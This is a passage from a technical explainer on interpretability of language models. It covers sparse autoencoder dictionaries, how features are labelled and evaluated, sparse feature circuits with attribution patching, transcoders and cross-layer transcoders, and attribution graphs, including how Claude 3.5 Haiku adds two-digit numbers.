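Neither company's model was open to outsiders, but researchers can now download dictionaries for many open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes JumpReLU SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, with roughly 16,000 to 1 million features each. The team added a penalty on features that fire too often, which removed all features active on more than 10% of tokens. Anyone can browse some of the results online in Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

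*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, May 2026) is the equivalent for Alibaba's Qwen models. It provides TopK SAEs for the residual stream of every layer in seven models. The SAEs have 50 or 100 active features per token, dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features, and almost no dead features. Six of the seven models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and adds SAEs for their attention and MLP outputs.

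Interest in improving the basic method has declined. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that fundamental research on SAEs is now a lower priority for the team, and McDougall and colleagues would rather use the dictionaries to study circuits and debug strange behaviour than design new types of SAE. Other teams have trained transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

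### How learned features get their labels

An SAE returns numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what those passages have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model typically reads the passages and writes a short description.

A second test can check the description. Bricken and colleagues gave it to Claude in a new conversation, had Claude predict how strongly the feature would fire on unseen passages, and compared the predictions with the real activations. McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test, in which a model sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

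The strongest examples can be misleading, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have only one meaning until we examine their weaker activations. Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues showed Claude examples from the whole range of activation, along with random passages and passages in which the same words appeared in other contexts.

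Descriptions are also often too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" scores well on a common automated test because it covers every case where the feature fires, even though it also covers many where the feature does not fire. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

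A good label for when a feature fires is not enough to show that the model has learned to use it. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The resulting features had a higher median score than the real model's features in the test that predicts activations. Many of these features fired on one particular token, which is very easy to describe. But the descriptions of the shuffled model's features were no better than chance at predicting which tokens the features would make more likely.

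### Why a low loss is not enough

Templeton and colleagues found that a lower training loss tended to come with more interpretable features, at least for a sensible choice of λ. But they call the loss only a proxy for interpretability, so the SAE with the best reconstruction and the fewest active features may not be the easiest to interpret.

Gao and colleagues give an extreme example of how the proxy can fail. An SAE with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. It would have no reconstruction error and would be as sparse as possible, with only one feature active at a time. But it would be useless, because it would list everything the model can compute without showing how the entries relate to each other.

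Reconstruction scores can also be misleading when a single direction accounts for most of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that about 99.9% of the variance in the activations they studied lay along one direction, because of a few extremely large values. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance by reconstructing that direction very accurately, but missed 33% of the variance outside it.

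How good a reconstruction looks also depends on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE's reconstruction into GPT-4, the reconstruction scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero. Yet GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing power as GPT-4.

To supplement these measures, *SAEBench* (2025) brings together tests of what SAEs can do, such as whether their features detect known concepts. Delisle and Tan note that SAEs with a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction don't reliably do better on such tests. However, the tests may themselves be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six of them using an artificial model with about 16,000 known features. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, several measures were noisy or failed to track how many of the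 true features an SAE had recovered. McDougall and colleagues say there is still no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

### Features for a whole message

Part of the difficulty is that researchers want different things from features. An ordinary SAE lists the active features separately for each token, so a 500-token message with 128 features per token gives 64,000 activations to read. Many of them concern grammar or word choice, which is of little use to someone who wants to know what a response is like overall.

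*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the residual stream over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trains an otherwise ordinary SAE on the averages. Details that vary from token to token mostly disappear, while properties that last throughout the message, such as its topic or tone, remain. Each message has about 128 active features in total, regardless of its length.

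In one example from Der and colleagues, a user asks Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answers 95. The ordinary SAE's top features are about digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE has a feature for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle. Der and colleagues picked this example for its clear contrast, but they also compared the two types of SAE on 2,000 messages, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

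The judge matched a list of features to the correct message out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. But when it chose which list described a message more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list 77% of the time according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), and 79.7% according to the full paper. An unusual word is a strong clue to which message a list came from, but it reveals little about the rest of the message.

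When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged SAE to rebuild the activations of individual tokens, its error was larger than if it had output all zeros.

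## How are separated features joined into a circuit?

An SAE lists the features active on each token, but it doesn't show which of them matter for a particular behaviour or how they affect each other. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for finding both in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. A revised version (2025) also applied the method to the larger Gemma-2-2B.

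Their main test case is subject-verb agreement. After "The teacher" a model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". We can measure this preference with a single number,

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. The method compares two inputs that differ only in the property under study. Here the *clean* input is "The teacher" and the *patch* input is "The teachers". The question is which features are responsible for the difference in m.

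### Treating features as parts of the model

The first step is to rewrite each activation x as

x = (f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …) + d + ε

Everything before ε is the SAE's reconstruction, where f stands for the features' activations and v for their directions. The last term, ε, is what the SAE did not reconstruct. The two sides are equal by definition, so we can replace x with the right-hand side without changing the model's output. But the features are now variables in the model's computation, so we can change one and see what happens.

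Every feature at every token position becomes a node in a graph, and so does every ε, which is therefore called an *error node*. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs: one for the token embeddings and three for each layer (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Each SAE has 32,768 features, so each token has over 600,000 possible feature nodes, of which about 1,900 are typically active.

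Marks and colleagues hold ε fixed when they calculate the effect of a feature. Because ε equals x minus the reconstruction, recalculating it after changing a feature would exactly cancel the resulting change in the reconstruction, and every feature would seem to have no effect.

### Estimating the effect of each node

The *indirect effect* (IE) of a node a is the change in m when we run the model on the clean input but give that one node its value from the patch input:

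IE = m(clean input, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean input)

This is activation patching applied to a feature instead of an attention head. If a feature responds to plural nouns, setting it to the value it takes on "teachers" while the model reads "The teacher" should raise m.

Calculating this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node. *Attribution patching* estimates it for all nodes at once, using gradients. The gradient of m with respect to a is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly, and a single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives this rate for every node. The estimate is

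IE ≈ (gradient at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Suppose the gradient is 0.5, and the feature's activation is 3 on the clean input and 1 on the patch input. The estimated effect is then 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1. The method needs only one forward pass for each input and one backward pass, however many nodes there are.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from 3 to 1, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the feature affects the output only through a later neuron with activation ReLU(2 − a), and m equals that activation. At a = 3 the neuron is off and the gradient is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect. But when a falls to 1, the neuron's activation is 1, so the true effect is 1.

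*Integrated gradients* reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values:

IE ≈ (1/N) × Σ (gradient at αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α going from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In our example, the ten points run from 1 to 2.8. The gradient is −1 at the five points below 2 and 0 at the other five, so the average is −0.5, and the estimate is −0.5 × −2 = 1. This is exact, but with other numbers the estimate would usually be slightly off.

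Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the researchers used them for their circuits, even though the method requires more computation.

### Choosing nodes and edges

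The next step is to average each node's effect over many pairs of inputs and keep the nodes whose average, ignoring its sign, is above a threshold. A circuit can therefore include features that push the model towards the wrong verb.

An edge from an earlier node u to a later node v gets a similar score, which estimates how much u affects m by way of v:

edge effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to v) × (gradient of v with respect to u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

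If u falls by 2, each unit of u adds 0.4 to v, and each unit of v adds 0.5 to m, then the edge effect is 0.5 × 0.4 × (−2) = −0.4. Some of the influence of one layer's residual stream on the next passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Those routes have their own edges, so the method subtracts their effects from the edge between the residual streams to avoid counting them twice.

Scoring nodes one at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose two features both signal that the subject is plural, and the model needs only one of them. Patching either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero and drop out of the circuit. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that gives each feature an on/off switch and searches for the smallest set of features that together maintain performance on the task. The resulting circuits were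 smaller than those found by applying a threshold to individual scores, and they explained the model's behaviour better.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A list of high-scoring nodes may still fail to reproduce the behaviour. To test a circuit C, we set every node outside it to its average value and measure m again. The *faithfulness* of C is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the score of the full model and m(∅) is the score with every node ablated. If the full model scores 3, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 2.6, the faithfulness is 1.6/2 = 0.8. A perfect circuit scores 1.

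*Completeness* tests whether the circuit leaves anything out. We ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and calculate the faithfulness of what remains. Ideally this is 0. A higher value means that other parts of the model can produce some of the behaviour without the circuit.

### The agreement experiment

Marks and colleagues tested their method on four types of sentence. The inputs in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

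| Structure | Example | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

They found circuits on one set of sentences and measured faithfulness on another. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while the same method applied to neurons needed around 1,500 to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' performance, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

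The features were also easier to understand than neurons. People with a background in machine learning rated both on a scale from 0 to 100. The features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62, random features averaged 53, and the neurons with the largest effects averaged 30.

These comparisons favor the feature circuits in several ways. An error node counts as one node, although in Pythia-70M it contains 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, and they report results without error nodes as well. Their neurons also include individual coordinates of the residual stream, which need not mean anything. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenged the comparison with neurons, as a later section explains.

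The faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. The omission is sensible, but it means the scores don't test whether the circuit correctly describes how the model first recognises a singular or plural noun.

### Agreement across a relative clause

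In "The girls that the teacher sees have", the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls", even though "teacher" is closer. To examine this case by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the Pythia circuit had a manageable 86 nodes. They could then label its features and trace two pathways.

In the first pathway, which is short, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural and then promote matching verbs, regardless of the sentence's structure.

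The second pathway starts with the same detectors but also deals with the clause in between:

1. At "girls", features detect a plural noun.
2. At "that", other features detect the start of a relative clause.
3. At "sees", the last word of the clause, attention brings in the information about the subject.
4. Features there promote the plural form "have" over "has".

Gemma-2-2B's circuit has the same two pathways, plus features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural. These features respond to the main noun of the phrase and stay active on every token until the phrase ends. They promote matching verbs throughout, but most strongly at the phrase's last token.

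In Pythia, the features that detect relative clauses often detect prepositional phrases too. The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have" shares over 85% of its features with the one for relative clauses, which suggests that the model handles both structures similarly. Both circuits overlap less with those for the other two types of sentence.

This account is easy to follow, but the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. Gemma's hand-labelled circuit has 223 nodes and the same score. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on average across the four structures, but a circuit of that size may not do well on any one of them. The two pathways seem to be real parts of the computation, since patching their features changes the model's preference, but on their own they recover about a fifth of that preference.

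Marks and colleagues also built circuits without writing pairs of sentences. They took passages in which Pythia-70M confidently predicted the right next token and grouped them by what was happening inside the model. Because they had no patch input to compare against, they estimated the effect of setting each node to zero. This gave them thousands of circuits, though they say evaluating these is still an open problem. One group seemed to be about continuing numbered lists. Its circuit combined general features for "the next number" with narrower ones that recognise a repeated pattern, such as "Chapter 3" followed by another "Chapter".

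### Why the errors stay in the graph

The SAEs for Pythia-70M left only 1 to 15% of the variance in activations unexplained, but the model relies on that remainder. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, the model's performance on the agreement task fell sharply, and adding more features didn't restore it. Removing the errors from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports a similar result for Gemma-2 2B, where ablating the residual stream's error nodes completely destroyed performance on agreement across a relative clause.

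The residual stream is probably more sensitive because it carries everything earlier layers have computed. An error in one MLP's output affects only what that layer adds, but an error in the stream affects all the information passing through it. Further errors also accumulate at every layer.

Keeping error nodes in the graph lets researchers measure how much of a behaviour the features fail to explain. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes tended to account for less of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and suggested using this share to judge SAE quality. But nobody can label an error node by looking at the text that activates it, so in the agreement circuits the researchers had to infer each one's role from its position. A later section covers what these errors contain.

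### When the linear estimate fails

The method depends on estimated effects, which can be wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error comes from non-linear steps later in the network, not from the component that researchers patch. This may explain why attribution patching is least accurate in early layers, which have the most computation after them.

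They propose a correction that takes into account how quickly the gradient itself changes, known as the curvature. For a single feature,

IE ≈ gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

In the example with a gradient of 0.5 and a change of −2, a curvature of 0.3 would add 0.6 to the original estimate of −1, making it −0.4. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, here 0.6. The original estimate is probably fine if the score is close to 0, but the error may be as large as the estimate if the score is near 1. Applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a model for which Zhang and Wang considered that integrated gradients took too much computation. They tested attention heads and neurons and left learned features to future work, noting that an SAE's encoder adds curvature of its own.

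Some encoders also produce sudden jumps, which neither a gradient nor a curvature can predict. In a TopK SAE, for example, a tiny change can push one feature out of the top k and let another in. Suppose k is 2, and changing a feature in the previous layer lowers Q's score from 0.52 to 0.47:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Linear prediction | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
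| P | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The linear prediction keeps P and Q because they were active before the change. In fact, R replaces Q.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs from neighbouring layers. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer 74 to 89% of the time. Li's solution is to predict the new score of every feature, including the inactive ones, and then pick the top k again. In one pair from Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 1 is as bad as predicting no change. The problem is much smaller for ReLU SAEs, the type that Marks and colleagues trained, because their features increase gradually from zero instead of jumping. For these, the ordinary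 linear prediction had an error of 0.075.

On subject-verb agreement, Li found that the new method predicted the model's output less accurately than the old one, even though it predicted the features more accurately. When the predicted activations replaced the real ones in the model, the average error in the predicted change to its verb preference was 0.285 with the new method and 0.146 with the old one. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

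The error node explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps but the model's real activation barely moves, so the error must jump in the opposite direction. Because Li's test held the error at its old value, the model received a jump that never happens in practice. With TopK SAEs, a circuit that treats features and errors as independent nodes can therefore give the wrong effect for changing a feature, even if it predicts every feature correctly.

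### Finding connections without interventions

Even estimated interventions are slow when there are hundreds of thousands of features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid them entirely. Their method, CircuitLasso, records feature activations on many inputs and then tries to predict each feature from the features in an earlier layer, using as few of them as possible. If Z₁ and Z₂ hold the activations in the earlier and later layers, the method looks for a table of connections A that minimises

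‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in A)

The penalty works like the sparsity penalty in an SAE, pushing most connections to zero. The remaining connections are the edges of the circuit. The method needs no backward passes through the model.

Yin and colleagues first tested CircuitLasso without learned features, on 16 small artificial transformers with known circuits and on the names task. It made an average of 3.16 mistakes per circuit, counting both missing and false edges, compared with 2.98 for a method based on integrated gradients. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds, and the other method took 49. Neither did especially well, since the artificial circuits have only about three edges on average. CircuitLasso found 40% of the true edges per circuit, and the other method found 49%.

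The savings were larger with learned features. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select the features to edit to remove gender bias from a classifier. SHIFT, an editing technique that Marks and colleagues built on their circuits (described in a later section), took 908 seconds. For this task, however, CircuitLasso only had to rank the features of a single layer.

CircuitLasso's main weakness is that features can predict each other without one affecting the other. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues traced a feature for words ending in "-self" back through five layers, and most of its connections made sense. But the circuit also linked it to a feature for hunger and thirst. They attribute this to the data, which consists of example sentences from linguistics publications, including "He said that himself was hungry." CircuitLasso averages each feature over the whole sentence, so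 two features can look connected because their words appear in the same sentences. Ablating the hunger feature and checking whether the "-self" feature changes would show whether the model uses the connection.

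## How has the search for circuits changed the way features are extracted?

An SAE splits the activations at one point in a model into features, but it doesn't describe the computation between one point and the next. When an MLP layer lies between two SAE features, the first affects the second through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's ReLU may be on or off depending on the input.

Even a single neuron can make the strength of the connection between two features depend on the input. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of two earlier features, and its output sets the activation of a later feature. When b is 2, each unit added to a adds a unit to the later feature, so the connection from a has strength 1. When b is 0, raising a from 0 to 1 has no effect, so the strength is 0 over that range.

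Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates a certain later feature on one input. But English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, and on other inputs the Polish surname feature might not affect it. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general answer, but doesn't show how much the connection matters on any single input.

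### Replacing the layer

Their solution is to train a *transcoder*, a sparse network that reads what an MLP layer reads and predicts what the layer writes. Its encoder and decoder are nearly the same as an SAE's, but its loss is different:

loss = ‖MLP(h) − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here h is the input to the MLP layer, ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, and f₁ to fₘ are the activations of its features. The important change is that a transcoder is trained to match the layer's output, whereas an SAE is trained to match its own input. A transcoder is itself an MLP layer with many more neurons, only a few of which are active at once, so researchers can replace the original layer with it.

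Each active transcoder feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, where the encoder weights of later features can pick it up. At a single token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j is

contribution = fᵢ × (decoder direction of i · encoder weights of j)

Feature i's activation changes with the input, but the dot product doesn't, so anyone with the weights can calculate it without running the model. If the dot product is 0.5, feature i contributes 1.5 when its activation is 3 and nothing when it is inactive.

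The later feature still has a ReLU, so it fires only if its contributions add up to enough. But this ReLU belongs to the feature itself, so the feature's activation shows whether it is on. We no longer have to keep track of thousands of neurons in between.

Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to understand as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each type from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing a layer's output with a transcoder's output harmed the model's predictions no more than replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction at the same sparsity. This comparison may be slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers tuned the learning rate for transcoders.

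Dunefsky and colleagues also tried transcoders on a task with a partly known circuit. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that neurons in the model's MLP 10 are important for this. Dunefsky's team ran the prompt with all 100 possible starting years and picked out the transcoder features whose activations varied most. The top features fired on certain ranges of starting years and made later years more likely.

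With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder did better at the task than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. The transcoder never fully matched the original layer, but a few of its features recovered most of the performance.

### Features that write to many layers

Using a separate transcoder for each layer can make circuits needlessly long. In many models the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, so several layers in a row may have to strengthen the same signal to keep newer information from drowning it out. Each layer's transcoder then learns its own copy of the same feature.

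To avoid these copies, Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. At layer ℓ, the feature activations are

aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓxℓ)

where xℓ is the residual stream. The predicted output of that layer's MLP is

ŷℓ = D₁→ℓa₁ + D₂→ℓa₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓaℓ

A feature has one set of encoder weights but a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. The third layer's output, for example, combines features from the first three layers.

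All the layers train together. The loss adds up their squared prediction errors, plus a sparsity penalty of

λ × tanh(c × ‖D‖ × a)

for each feature, where a is its activation and ‖D‖ is the length of all its decoder directions joined into one long list. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, at a speed set by c. A strong activation therefore costs little more than a moderate one, which brings the penalty closer to counting the active features.

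Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, 88 features were active per token in the largest CLT for the research model, and 235 in the largest for Haiku. CLTs take a lot of compute to train because of their extra decoders. The team estimates that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9B version about 3,800 hours.

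### From a replacement model to a graph

Substituting a CLT for all of a model's MLP layers, while keeping its attention layers the same, gives a *replacement model*. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of test cases. The test cases were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

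A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time can't reliably explain a particular output. The researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt, with two changes:

1. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction. These differences are error nodes, like those in the SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues.
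2. They freeze the attention patterns at the values from the original run. They do the same for the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This doesn't show that its features are right, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Freezing the attention and normalisation removes every non-linear step except the features' thresholds.

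The resulting *attribution graph* has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. The weight of an edge from a feature is

edge = activation of the source × virtual weight

The virtual weight sums all the direct routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder weights. Some routes go straight through the residual stream and have the same strength on every prompt, although the model never uses many of the connections implied by the weights alone. Other routes go through attention heads, so their strength depends on the frozen attention pattern.

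The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. If a feature receives 1.8 from one feature, −0.4 from another and 0.6 from an error node, its value is 2.0.

For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter in the right position. These in turn activate features that promote "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one *supernode* because only the initial D matters here. They form these groups by hand, since no automatic method worked well enough.

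Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If the matrix A contains the rescaled edges, then A² covers all two-step paths, A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

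B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then prune the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and leaves one edge in 500. For one acronym prompt, 55 nodes remained.

### How much of the model do the graphs capture?

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature receives 75% from the prompt and 25% from another error node. Then 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt, so the *replacement score* is 0.60. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Here it lies between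 0.75 and 0.80.

Ameisen and colleagues list the following figures alongside example graphs for the 18-layer model, using 10 million features of each type:

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the cross-layer version's advantage probably comes mostly from its shorter paths. If about 80% of the influence survives each step, about 60% survives 2.3 steps. At 78% per step, about 40% survives 3.7 steps. These results are close to the two replacement scores, although the path lengths and the scores come from graphs of different prompts.

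The difference was much larger for one prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Its per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features in the first layer replaced the whole path.

Other groups have also found that CLTs produce better graphs. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that CLTs outperformed per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. They also found that imitating the model more closely didn't always produce a better graph. Further training of one set of transcoders reduced the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

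Neither score shows whether the model works the way the graph suggests. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how the original model's later features changed. The rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the measured effects was 0.72. Some of this agreement is automatic, because with attention frozen, ablating a feature is almost certain to affect its immediate neighbours as predicted. The predicted effects on features further along the chain are a stronger test of the graph.

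The graphs are less reliable across many layers. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a short chain of features than for one that runs through most of the model.

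### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can check exactly when a feature fires. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity. They then built a graph for "calc: 36+59=", which the model correctly completes with 95.

The graph splits the problem into two parts that run in parallel. (An underscore stands for any preceding digits.)

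1. In the ones-digit pathway, features for "_6" and "_9" activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for a sum ending in 5.
2. In the magnitude pathway, features for the approximate size of each number lead to features for a sum of around 92.
3. Together, the two pathways activate features for 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The "_6 + _9" feature is like an entry in a lookup table. It may seem like an unnecessary step, but no feature could recognise a sum directly from the two separate numbers. Before its threshold, a feature's value v is just a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Suppose we want a feature that fires whenever two digits add up to 5. We know that

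v(1, 4) + v(2, 3) = v(1, 3) + v(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same contributions. If the feature fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. The solution is to recognise particular pairs first and combine them in a later step.

To test the two pathways, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features' activations. Suppressing "_6" also suppressed the "_6 + _9" feature and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the magnitude pathway mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. This has the right tens digit, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. But suppressing "_9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment is good evidence that the pathways are separate, but it doesn't give a simple rule for what happens when one of them loses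 its input.

Suppressing the size features had the opposite effect, disrupting the magnitude pathway without affecting the ones digit.

A lookup table may be only part of how models add, however. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues note that attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure, and suspect that transcoders can break a continuous shape into many separate features. They compare a graph to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. The graph shows how the model computed one sum, but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

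### Why does the model look where it does?

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the graph linear, but the graph then omits how the model computed them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Earlier work on two-layer models explained this kind of copying through induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could be seen as a step backwards in this respect.

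Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. A head decides how much one token (the query) attends to another (the key) by calculating a score,

score = qᵀWk

where q and k are the residual streams at the two tokens and W is a matrix of the head's weights. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

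contribution of a pair = aᵢ × bⱼ × (uᵢᵀWvⱼ)

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query token, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key token. If the activations are 3 and 5 and the last factor is 0.2, the pair adds 3 to the score. Bias and error terms make up the rest of the score.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the largest contributions reveal two steps:

1. At the first "Sally", some heads match features for first names with features for titles. They attend to "Aunt" and carry over the information that Sally is an aunt's name.
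2. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular. They find "Sally" and copy it.

When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what the second set of heads could match, the model predicted common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

The method has also revealed mechanisms that the researchers didn't expect. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, while others do so if they don't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the right colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing yellow features with red ones in the heads' query inputs changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help the model check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

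This extension loses some of the advantages of transcoders. Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which head was responsible for each edge, but the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They kept the routes short by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only neighbouring layers. Those connections pass through the original MLPs again, so they are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. They also tried methods that add features for the attention layers, but these accumulated more error.

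A high score also doesn't guarantee that a head will attend mostly to that token, because attention depends on how the score compares with those of other tokens. Researchers still have to look by hand for whatever kept the other scores low.

### When a transcoder finds a different route

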